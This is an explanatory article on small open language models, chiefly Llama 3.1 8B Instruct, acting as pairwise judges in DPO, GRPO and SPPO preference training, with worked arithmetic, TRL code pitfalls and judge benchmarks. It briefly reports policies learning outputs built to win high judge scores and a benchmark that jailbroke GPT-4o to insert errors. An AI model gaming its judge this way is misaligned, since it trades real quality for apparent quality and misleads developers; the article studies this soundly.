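# Small open language models as judges of paired outputs in preference training

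## What is a small open judge, and why use one in preference training?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of outputs for the same prompt, mark the better output in each pair, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce that output and less likely to produce the other. At first people did the marking, but since 2022 developers have also used language models. A language model that compares or grades outputs following a written prompt is called a judge. A small open judge is one whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor. The usual example is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024.

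### Policy, reference model, preference pair

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or may continue with more questions. Developers make the model usable through instruction tuning, which trains it further on instructions paired with good responses, often written by people. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the resulting model can also follow instructions that were not in its training set. They add that a further stage, preference training, is useful because people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert response themselves.

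In that further stage, the model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is usually written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model produces output $y$ for prompt $x$, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in $y$. A preference pair consists of a prompt and two outputs. The standard names for these outputs, given in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), are the chosen output $y_w$ (w for winning) and the rejected output $y_l$ (l for losing). The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen earlier copy of the policy, normally the instruction-tuned model with which training began. Training keeps the policy close to the reference model because the policy can otherwise drift into outputs unlike any that people compared, or collapse onto a handful of answers that score well.

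### The DPO loss

The older way of using preference pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), takes two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ into a number $r(x,y)$. Training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that output $y_1$ beats output $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then use reinforcement learning to increase the policy's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

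Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model can drop out. The policy that best solves the second step has a known form: the reference model's probability for each output, multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divided by a normalising term $Z(x)$. Turned around, the same equation expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

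$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

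$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$ of preference pairs, and $\theta$ is the policy's weights, which training adjusts. The ratio inside $\Delta(y)$ is how many times more probable an output is under the policy than under the reference model. $\Delta(y_w)$ measures this change for the chosen output and $\Delta(y_l)$ for the rejected one. When training begins, the policy and reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both values of $\Delta$ are 0, and every pair contributes a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as $\Delta(y_w)$ rises relative to $\Delta(y_l)$. Because the loss depends only on the difference between them, it can fall even when the chosen output becomes less probable, as long as the rejected output's probability falls by a larger factor. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) modifies the loss partly to prevent this.

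The setting $\beta$ controls how closely the policy must stay to the reference model. To raise $\sigma$ in the loss to 0.9 for a pair, training must increase the odds of the chosen output over the rejected one, relative to the reference model, by a factor of $9^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 81 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 3.5 billion when $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the example commands of Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, the documentation of an open-source training tool. Both factors apply to whole outputs, so spread over 400 tokens the larger one is a shift of less than 6% per token. Still, a low $\beta$ lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the loss flattens out.

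DPO's gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the policy currently orders it, as measured by the policy's implicit reward, $\beta \log (\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The formula is the same whether a domain expert, a crowdworker or an 8-billion-parameter model decides which output gets the label $y_w$. Swapping one for another is therefore a trivial engineering change, and the only difficulty is getting good labels.

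The other common training method in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the policy produces a group of outputs (64 in the original experiments), and each output receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes outputs with above-average rewards more probable and those with below-average rewards less probable. The original version also penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, but later papers such as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omit this penalty.

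Both of those later works train on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, so no judge is needed. No such program exists for an essay or a piece of advice, so the reward has to come from a person or a model.

### AI feedback from 2022 to 2024

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without using human labels for harm. They sampled two responses to each harmful prompt and asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which was better according to a principle from a list of about ten. They mixed these choices with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human labels for harm. On 438 test comparisons, however, larger models picked the better response more often,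 and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match reward models trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues also said that for AI to supervise AI, the supervisor's ability has to grow along with that of the system it supervises. A fixed 8-billion-parameter judge is far below that size and does not improve as the system it supervises does, though a model of that size from 2024 is much better than one from 2022.

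The next step came from evaluation. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheaper alternative to human votes for ranking chatbots on open-ended questions. They found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. In 2024, Shangmin Guo and colleagues used a judge during training, in a method called online AI feedback. At each training iteration, the current policy produces two outputs and a prompted model picks one. The pairs therefore reflect the policy as it changes, whereas a dataset collected in advance would become outdated. Hugging Face has since added the method to its training library, where the user supplies either a judge or a reward model.

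### Prompted judges, reward models and PairRM

A prompted judge is an ordinary instruction-tuned model with a task description in its prompt. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write the operation as $R = J(C_1, \ldots, C_n)$, where the judge $J$ receives $n$ candidate outputs and returns a result $R$. Judging one candidate is called pointwise and typically produces a score, while judging two is called pairwise and typically produces a choice between them. Zheng and colleagues list drawbacks of both methods. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, while single scores can miss small differences between candidates and tend to shift more when the judge model changes.

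Prompts for judges vary. Of the prompted judges in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, the simplest only states which response is better, without explanation. Another writes its own answer to the question, then analyses both responses, then gives a verdict. A model used as released, with only a prompt, is a zero-shot judge. A model fine-tuned on examples of judgments is a trained judge; *FairJudge* (2026) names JudgeLM, PandaLM and Prometheus among the attempts to build one. With a zero-shot judge, developers can change the standard of judgment by adding a sentence to the prompt, without collecting data or training a model.

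A reward model can't be adjusted this way. Its standard of judgment comes from the preference data it was trained on, so changing the standard means training it again. It usually writes no text, and it scores each output separately. Separate scoring has one clear advantage in labelling pairs, because the order of the outputs can't affect their scores.

PairRM falls between the two. It grew out of *LLM-Blender*, in which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) argued that the outputs of good models often differ only slightly, and that even people struggle to rate them one at a time. Their ranker reads the prompt and both outputs in one pass so that it can compare them directly. The order of the outputs can still affect its result, so they shuffled the order during training to counter this. According to LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, the released model has 0.4 billion parameters,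 about a twentieth of Llama 3.1 8B, and was trained on six datasets of human preferences. It returns a score for each output and no text. Although its makers call it a reward model, each score is meaningful only relative to the other output's score. It can read only 412 tokens of each output, which limits its use on long answers.

Even a labeller this small can improve a much larger policy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, used PairRM in place of human labels and ran two rounds of DPO on fresh outputs from Llama 3 8B Instruct, the predecessor of the 3.1 model. Its win rate rose from 24.6% to 44.5%. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the policy's output to a fixed reference response, corrected for length. With the same recipe, the win rate of Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, fell from 5.8% to 5.6%.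 The outcome therefore depended heavily on the policy, even with the same labeller.

### Llama 3.1 8B Instruct

Meta released the Llama 3.1 family on 23 July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The smallest has a context of 128,000 tokens, ample for a prompt, two long outputs and detailed instructions (Meta, *Llama 3.1 8B* model card). Meta made the chat versions using several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (keeping the best of several outputs) and DPO (Meta, *Introducing Llama 3.1*, 2024). The judge is therefore itself a product of preference training, and its choices presumably partly reflect the preferences that Meta collected.

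The first reason to use a small open judge is cost. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card, and Meta advertises running Llama models on a laptop. Preference training can require many comparisons. A single group of 64 outputs, the size used in the original GRPO experiments, contains 2,016 possible pairs, and few projects could afford to buy that many comparisons per prompt from a commercial provider. Running the judge locally also keeps prompts and outputs on site, which matters for medical or company data.

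Meta's licence for Llama is another advantage. Since version 3.1, it has let developers use the models' outputs to improve other models. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change but said researchers had mostly ignored the old ban. Anyone who distributes a model improved with Llama's "outputs or results" must begin the model's name with "Llama", and this wording seems broad enough to cover a judge's verdicts.

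For research, the strongest reason to use a small open judge may be that the model never changes. If a company offers a model only as an online service, it can update or withdraw it, making experiments that relied on it impossible to repeat. Meta lists Llama 3.1 as a static model, and anyone may keep a copy. The chip company Positron AI distributes a copy of *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* that is byte-identical to a specific version of Meta's files, with checksums so that others can confirm it. A second laboratory can therefore run the same judge on the same pairs and should get the same verdicts, apart from the effects of random sampling and small numerical differences between machines. Other models of similar size, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, share most of these advantages.

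Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and it was already well behind the best when it came out. GPQA tests graduate-level science with four-option questions, so guessing earns about 25%. Meta reported 30.4% on it for the 8B model and 50.7% for the 405B model. On the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 51.9% and 73.8%. The gap was narrower on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, where they scored 80.4% and 88.6%. As a judge, the 8B model can usually follow a request to compare two answers and reply with a letter, but on hard questions it often could not have produced the right answer itself.

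A small open model is attractive as a policy for the same reasons it is attractive as a judge. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, applies DPO to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four GPUs. When a study uses the same model in both roles, the judge and policy start from identical weights, so the judge is no more capable than the model whose outputs it compares. If training works, the policy then surpasses the judge, whose weights don't change.

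## How does a verdict on an old and a new output become a training signal?

The training loop requires only a policy, a judge and a list of prompts. Each pass turns a batch of prompts into labelled pairs and updates the policy on them.

### One pass through the loop

The policy first writes two outputs for the same prompt. It has to choose its tokens partly at random, because always taking the most probable token would produce the same output twice. The temperature controls this randomness and defaults to 0.9 in the online DPO trainer of TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. The trainer also cuts outputs off at 64 tokens by default, so a judge would receive few complete essays unless the user raised the limit.

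Next, the software pastes the prompt and both outputs into the judge's prompt. The standard template that Hugging Face wrote for TRL opens with a request for "a leaderboard for various large language models". It labels the outputs 0 and 1, and the judge must reply with only the label of the better one. When both outputs come from one policy, the description of a leaderboard is false, though probably harmless. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small policies such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with judges and gave the judges fuller rules on following instructions precisely and on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They also added formatting guardrails, because policies in their early runs had learned to write outputs designed to get high scores from the judge.

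The software must also decide which output the judge sees first. Judges tend to favour one position (a later section covers how strongly), so TRL gives each pair a 50% chance of being swapped and undoes any swap after the verdict. This gives each output an equal chance of being in the favoured position, but it doesn't make any single verdict more accurate. Cancelling the effect of position on a particular pair requires a second call with the order reversed.

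One way to read the verdict is to parse the judge's text, as TRL does. TRL limits the judge to a single token and accepts only a 0 or a 1. Its call sets no temperature, so the server's default determines whether the reply is the judge's most probable token or a random draw. A judge that writes an explanation before its decision needs more tokens and a parser to find the decision.

The other way is to ignore the text and read the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two possible answers. If the answers are the letters A and B, and $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the model's raw scores for those two tokens, the probability of A relative to B is

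$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

A judge that gives A a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 would most likely both print A, so the probability preserves information that the text loses. But it can also mislead. If A and B together had only a 3% chance of coming next, the judge would probably have written something else, perhaps "Both", and the ratio of their probabilities means little.

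Some judge templates, such as the one by Zheng and colleagues, allow ties, while TRL's forces a choice. *Judging AI with AI*, a guide from the financial data company LSEG, reproduces the Zheng template to show how simple a judge prompt can be. A tie has no chosen output, so developers who train with ordinary DPO have to drop the pair.

Some judge replies can't be parsed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned judges that reason before they decide, and after the first stage of fine-tuning, 5–10% of replies were malformed, for example because the text repeated itself or never stopped. A second stage cut this to under 1%. TRL's judge code returns −1 for an unreadable reply and leaves the caller to handle it. The 2025 version undoes a swap of the two outputs by subtracting the verdict from 1, which correctly exchanges 0 and 1 but mistakenly turns −1 into 2. A training script that checks only for −1 would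 miss about half of the failures, and one that checks only whether the verdict equals 0 would count every failure as a win for the second output.

NVIDIA's *nemo_gym.judge*, the documentation of another training toolkit, distinguishes two kinds of failure. If the call to the judge fails, for example because the server timed out, the toolkit sets the case aside and can retry it. If the judge's reply arrives but makes no sense, the toolkit marks the answer being graded as wrong. That is reasonable when grading one answer against a key, but in a comparison a senseless reply gives no reason to mark either output as worse, so dropping the pair is safer.

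Once the software has a usable verdict, it labels the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, computes the DPO loss for the batch and adjusts the policy's weights.

### One prompt, worked through

Suppose a prompt asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The policy writes $y_1$, which correctly explains that starch recrystallises fastest a little above freezing, and $y_2$, which attributes the staling to dry air. The figures below are invented, but a real run would do the same arithmetic.

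With $y_1$ in slot A, the judge gives A a probability of 0.85. With the order reversed, slot A holds $y_2$ and gets 0.40, which leaves 0.60 for $y_1$. The judge gives $y_1$ the higher probability in both orders, but by a smaller margin when it is in slot B. To separate the effect of the slot from that of the content, we can convert the probabilities to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which for $y_1$ are 1.73 in slot A and 0.41 in slot B. If slot A adds a fixed amount $s$ to an output's log-odds and slot B subtracts the same amount, then the content contributes $(1.73 + 0.41)/2 = 1.07$ and the slot effect is $s = (1.73 - 0.41)/2 = 0.66$. Without the slot effect, the judge's probability for $y_1$ would be $\sigma(1.07)$, or about 0.745.

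A developer who reads only the text sees two verdicts for $y_1$, which becomes $y_w$. If slot A had received 0.60 in the reversed order, the judge would have answered A both times, choosing a different output each time. A developer who made both calls could notice this contradiction and drop the pair, but with only one call, the randomly chosen order would have determined the winner.

Now for the DPO term. Say the log-probability of $y_1$ is −52.0 under the reference model and −50.5 under the current policy, so that $\Delta(y_1) = 1.5$. For $y_2$ the figures are −47.0 and −48.0, so $\Delta(y_2) = -1.0$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the pair contributes

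$$-\log \sigma\big(0.1 \times [1.5 - (-1.0)]\big) = -\log \sigma(0.25) \approx 0.576$$

That is below the 0.693 at which every pair starts, because the policy has already moved in the direction of this verdict. The gradient raises the log-probability of $y_1$ and lowers that of $y_2$, each with weight $\beta(1 - \sigma(0.25)) \approx 0.044$. If the judge had chosen $y_2$, the loss would have been 0.826, and the gradient would have pushed in the opposite direction with weight 0.056. A wrong verdict here therefore gets about 28% more weight than a right one, because DPO gives more weight to a verdict the policy disagrees with, whether the policy or the judge is mistaken.

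Developers can also use the probability itself as a soft label. With $p = 0.745$, the loss is 0.745 times the loss for one labelling plus 0.255 times the loss for the other. If $m$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$, here 0.25, the slope of this mixed loss is $\sigma(m) - p = 0.562 - 0.745 = -0.183$, against −0.438 for the hard label. The soft-label slope reaches zero when $\sigma(m)$ reaches 0.745, whereas the hard-label slope shrinks as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) trains on a mixture of hard labels and soft labels from a separate preference model. Developers can also train on ties by giving them a soft label of 1/2, which pulls the relative odds of the two outputs back towards their value under the reference model.

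### What the verdict compares

So far both outputs have come from the current policy, so a verdict records which of two samples of the policy's existing behaviour the judge prefers. Because both are independent draws from the same distribution, the order in which they were drawn carries no information about their length, style or quality. A judge that always answered A would therefore produce labels unrelated to content, which would waste comparisons but not steer the policy towards any particular kind of output. This holds only if the developer draws both outputs in the same way, with the same temperature and instructions. Even then, a judge that prefers longer outputs can bias the labels, because one of the two is usually longer.

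A developer may instead pair a new output with one from an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from earlier in training). The verdict then measures whether training since that checkpoint has moved the policy towards outputs the judge picks. However, "new" and "old" are no longer interchangeable labels, so if the software always puts the new output in slot A, the verdict mixes the effect of training with the judge's lean towards that slot. If the lean of 0.66 towards slot A in the worked example held for every pair, the judge would pick the new output in about 66% of comparisons even if the policy had not changed.

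Randomising the order solves that part of the problem. Arize, which sells tools for testing AI systems, describes this method in its documentation for comparing a new model with a baseline. The software labels the outputs only as "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2" and draws their order at random, with a seed derived from the inputs so that a repeated run uses the same order. But random order doesn't remove biases towards features of the text, such as its length. If the policy's outputs have grown from 200 to 300 tokens since the checkpoint, the new output will be longer in most pairs. A judge that favours length will then tend to choose the new output, which will look like progress, and training on its verdicts will make the outputs longer still. Training that makes old outputs less probable will also achieve little if the policy already rarely produces them.

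*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that takes this asymmetry to its limit. It uses no judge and always labels the human-written response as the winner and the policy's output as the loser, so the label records only where a text came from. This works as long as the human responses are better, which becomes less likely as the policy improves.

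In a third arrangement, the policy writes a draft, receives an instruction to improve it, and writes a revision. The verdict measures whether revising helped. If it did, DPO can train the policy to give the improved answer straight away, by treating both texts as outputs for the original prompt. The comparison is inherently asymmetric, because the policy had the draft and the instruction to improve it when writing the revision. Revisions will often be longer than drafts, contain more caveats, or open by announcing an improved version. A judge that favours any of these features will prefer revisions regardless of their substance, and the policy will learn to reproduce the features, possibly including the announcement.

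Finally, a developer can use verdicts to accept or discard a whole update. After training a candidate policy, the developer has it and the current policy answer the same held-out prompts, and keeps the candidate only if its win rate passes a threshold. The verdicts measure the update's average effect and yield a single yes or no, without entering the gradient. On 400 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so 52% is compatible with no improvement. Telling 52% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence takes about 2,400 prompts, which is practical with a small local judge. More prompts don't correct a judge's bias toward one slot. If the candidate were always in slot A, the judge above would approve nearly every update that did no harm and some that did harm.

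### Shares of wins in a group

GRPO needs a number for each output, while a pairwise judge supplies only winners. Liu and colleagues bridge the gap by comparing the outputs in a group with one another. In a group of $G$ outputs, the reward of output $y_i$ is its share of wins against the rest:

$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}\big[J(y_i, y_j) = y_i\big]$$

$J$ is the judge's choice, and the bracket is 1 when the judge chooses $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. If four outputs have three, two, one and no wins, their rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. GRPO subtracts the mean of 1/2 and divides by the standard deviation of about 0.37, which gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

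The mean reward is always 1/2 if each pair has exactly one winner. (Liu and colleagues give it as zero, which is true after GRPO subtracts the mean.) A policy that improves at everything therefore gets the same average reward as one that gets worse, so the training reward doesn't measure progress. To track progress, Liu and colleagues compared the policy's outputs with those of a fixed outside model, GPT-4o.

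The training signal can also vanish. If the judge prefers the first of three outputs to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each output wins half its comparisons and the policy learns nothing from the group. The effect of a judge's preference for one slot depends on how the developer organises the calls. A judge that always picks the output shown first gives every output a reward of 1 if the software judges each pair in both orders and credits each output only for calls in which it came first. If the software instead makes one call per pair and always shows the lower-numbered output first, output 1 gets the top reward and the last output gets zero. This signal is as strong as a real ranking but reflects only the numbering, which is arbitrary, so it should average out over many prompts.

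A group of $G$ outputs has $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of comparisons this reward needs grows with the square of the group size. A group of 8, the size Liu and colleagues used, has 28 pairs, and a group of 16 has 120. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, while pointwise scoring takes one call per output. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as with a pointwise judge on the same hardware, so they ran no larger pairwise experiments. Their pointwise runs lasted up to 1,200 steps and about 120 hours, using four machines of eight A100 GPUs for the policy and another four for the reasoning judges. A run six times as long would take about a month.

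The developer can reduce the number of judge calls by comparing each output with only two or three randomly drawn opponents. The number of calls then grows in proportion to the group size, but the reward is coarser (with two opponents it can only be 0, 1/2 or 1). Another option is to compare every output with one fixed anchor text. The anchor may differ from the policy's outputs in length or style, but the contrast among the outputs stays fair because they all face the same anchor. The anchor should be about as good as the policy's outputs, because if every output beats it, all the rewards are equal.

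### Repeated rounds with a pairwise ranker

Wu and colleagues' method, SPPO, also works with shares of wins but fits the policy to them directly. In round $t$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes $K$ outputs for each prompt. PairRM, the small ranker described earlier, estimates for each pair the probability that one output beats the other, and averaging over opponents gives each output an estimated win rate $\hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t)$. If the developer compares all $K$ outputs with one another, the number of comparisons again grows with $K^2$. Training then minimises

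$$\left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta \Big[ \hat{P}(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2} \Big] \right)^2$$

averaged over the outputs, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. An output that wins half of its comparisons has a target of zero, so its probability should stay the same. With $\eta = 10$, an output that wins 80% has a target of 3, so it should become about 20 times as probable. The resulting policy writes the outputs for the next round and also replaces $\pi_t$ as the reference model.

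PairRM only compares outputs of the same policy, never a new policy's output with an old one's, so the comparison is symmetric. The loss measures change relative to the previous policy.

Under DPO, the chosen output can become less likely even as the loss falls. SPPO counters this by giving each output its own target. With only two outputs and a definite verdict, the target log-ratio is $+\eta/2$ for the winner and $-\eta/2$ for the loser.

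Wu and colleagues avoid giving each output a single score because preferences can run in circles, as with the three outputs above, and no set of scores can represent a circle. They treat training as a game in which two policies each write an output, and the policy whose output the judge prefers wins. They seek an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. They prove that the average of the policies over $T$ rounds approaches this equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, assuming that each round solves its fitting problem exactly. When PairRM is the judge, however, the theorem applies to PairRM's preferences, which may differ from people's.

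Wu and colleagues used SPPO with 60,000 prompts and no text or labels from a stronger model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose to 38.77% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 28.53% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a gain of more than 11 points for each. They report that repeated DPO with PairRM tended to lower scores on other benchmarks and that SPPO didn't. But Sun and colleagues, who also started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reached 44.5% after two rounds of DPO with PairRM. The set-ups may differ in more than the loss, but this result makes it doubtful that SPPO's loss produced most of the gain.

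Repeated DPO, usually called iterative DPO, is the more common recipe. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the current policy writes $K$ outputs per prompt, a preference model picks the pair with the clearest winner, in effect the best and worst outputs, and ordinary DPO trains the policy on that pair. The next round uses new prompts and the updated policy. A preference model that scores outputs separately needs only $K$ scores to find the pair, while a pairwise judge needs many more comparisons.

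Developers generate fresh pairs during training because they seem to work better than a fixed dataset. Hugging Face trained models from Pythia, a family of small research models, to summarise posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. At 1 billion parameters, online DPO, which used fresh pairs labelled by a reward model, won 54.2% of comparisons, while DPO on a fixed dataset won 42.2%. At 6.9 billion parameters, the figures were 79.6% and 70.1%.

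The usual explanation is that the policy learns from its own current mistakes. Zhang and colleagues think this is only part of the reason. They ran both kinds of DPO on Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, starting from the same preference data. The iterative version consistently did better, even though its preference model was trained on that same data and started from the same model as the policy. The preference model also judged newly written outputs more accurately than the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy did. So a judge can be useful without being larger than the policy. However, their preference model was trained for the task, while a zero-shot Llama 3.1 8B has only its general instruction tuning.

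### Plugging a judge into TRL

A judge in TRL is code that takes a list of prompts and a list of output pairs, and returns 0 for each pair in which the first output wins and 1 for each in which the second wins. In versions of the online DPO trainer up to early 2026, the user only had to pass this object to the trainer as the `judge` argument. Hugging Face supplied a wrapper for PairRM, one for OpenAI's models and one for models that it hosts. The wrapper for hosted models uses Llama 3 70B Instruct by default, but the user can switch to an 8B judge by changing the model's name. The OpenAI wrapper stops after 1,000 requests unless the user raises the limit. After that it issues a single warning and returns −1 for every pair, so a script that doesn't check for this value could continue training on meaningless labels.

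Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), a post on the library's first stable release, says the judge abstraction "was never really used" and remains mostly as legacy. The developers moved it to the experimental part of the library, and by version 1.3 the online DPO trainer no longer had a `judge` argument. It accepts only reward functions, which take the prompts and outputs and return a number for each output.

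A pairwise judge can still supply the reward, with a little more work. The user writes a reward function that groups the outputs by prompt, calls the judge on each pair, and returns 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, or each output's share of wins if the trainer is GRPO. The function needs all the outputs for a prompt at once, so it can fail if the software splits a group across several GPUs. In a tie, both outputs get the same reward, and in online DPO the label then depends on how the trainer handles equal rewards.

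The direction of a verdict is easy to reverse by mistake. Hugging Face's *Judges*, the documentation of the old interface, includes an example of a custom judge meant to prefer the shorter output. The code returns 0 when the first output is longer, and 0 means that the first output wins, so the judge prefers the longer one. Testing the judge on a few pairs with obvious winners would reveal the mistake, but the training loss would not, because it falls just as smoothly on reversed labels.

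## How accurate is an 8B judge, and how is that measured?

A few pairs with obvious winners are enough to catch reversed labels, but not to measure how often a judge is right on harder pairs. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are collections of pairs in which they already know the better output. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct picks the right output in 93% of the easy chat pairs in one benchmark and in about 55% of the pairs in another, where guessing would give 50%. The more closely a training run's pairs resemble a benchmark's, the better that benchmark's figure applies to the run.

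### Where the pairs and labels come from

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected output. Most of the 358 Chat pairs match an output from a strong model with one from a weak model, for example GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, an early small chatbot. The 456 Chat Hard pairs are mostly designed to mislead the judge, for example with a rejected output that reads well but answers a slightly different prompt. In the Safety pairs, the chosen output is a refusal if the request is dangerous and an answer if it only sounds dangerous. The Reasoning pairs match correct code with buggy code, and human solutions to maths problems with a model's wrong solutions.

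Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, objected to pairing a strong model's output with a weak model's, because a judge can do well by recognising the strong model's style without checking the content. They had GPT-4o write both outputs for most prompts. For chat questions, they used a jailbreak to make it insert factual errors, which human annotators confirmed. For maths and code, they sampled several answers and used answer keys and unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. The differences can be tiny. In one example, two descriptions of Schrödinger's cat differ only in whether they mention superposition (correct) or entanglement (wrong), and a reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong one.

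Each RM-Bench answer exists in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. A comparison is easy if the correct answer has the more elaborate style, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The reward model with the best average, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones.

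*JudgeBench* also uses pairs written by a single model. GPT-4o gave several answers to each of a set of difficult questions from exams, logic puzzles, and maths and coding contests. The benchmark keeps only the questions that GPT-4o got right at least once and wrong at least once, and pairs a right answer with a wrong one. The idea is that a model that answers a question inconsistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This produced 350 pairs, and the same method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced another 270.

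*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two halves with different kinds of labels. The Preference half contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. The Correctness half takes 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks whose answers a program can check. For each prompt, one of four models wrote 32 answers, from which Frick and colleagues drew five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. They generally dropped prompts on which the model was right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Since both answers in a pair come from the same model at its normal settings, this half comes closest to the pairs that a policy produces in training.

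### Three ways to count

Single-order accuracy is the simplest measure. The judge sees each pair once, usually with the two outputs in random order. The score is the share of pairs for which it picks the right output, and guessing gives 50%.

Position-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs a judge gets right in both orders. A judge that tosses a coin each time would score 25%, one that always chooses slot A would score 0%, and one that chooses by some irrelevant feature of the text, which doesn't change with the order, would score 50%. *JudgeBench* uses this measure but takes 50% as the random baseline, so it misleadingly describes several trained judges as far below random. One of them, JudgeLM-7B, scored 25.1%, about what coin tosses would give.

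*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both measures for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On PPE Correctness, the model was right on 54.7% of pairs in one order, 54.1% in the other, and 30.2% in both. The order therefore determined whether the label was correct for 48.4% of pairs, and the model was wrong in both orders for 21.4%. Among the pairs where order made no difference, it was right 59% of the time.

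The choice of measure can also distort comparisons between kinds of judge. On JudgeBench, Skywork's reward model scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from, scored 40.9% zero-shot. But the order of the outputs can lower the zero-shot model's score and not the reward model's. In Whitehouse and colleagues' tests, the zero-shot model was right about 55% of the time when averaged over the two orders. By that measure, the reward model's lead is closer to 7 points than 21, though the judge prompts differed.

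AUC measures judges that score outputs one at a time, and is the probability that a randomly drawn correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers to a prompt score 8, 7 and 5, and two wrong ones score 7 and 4. The correct answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairings and ties in one, so the AUC is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

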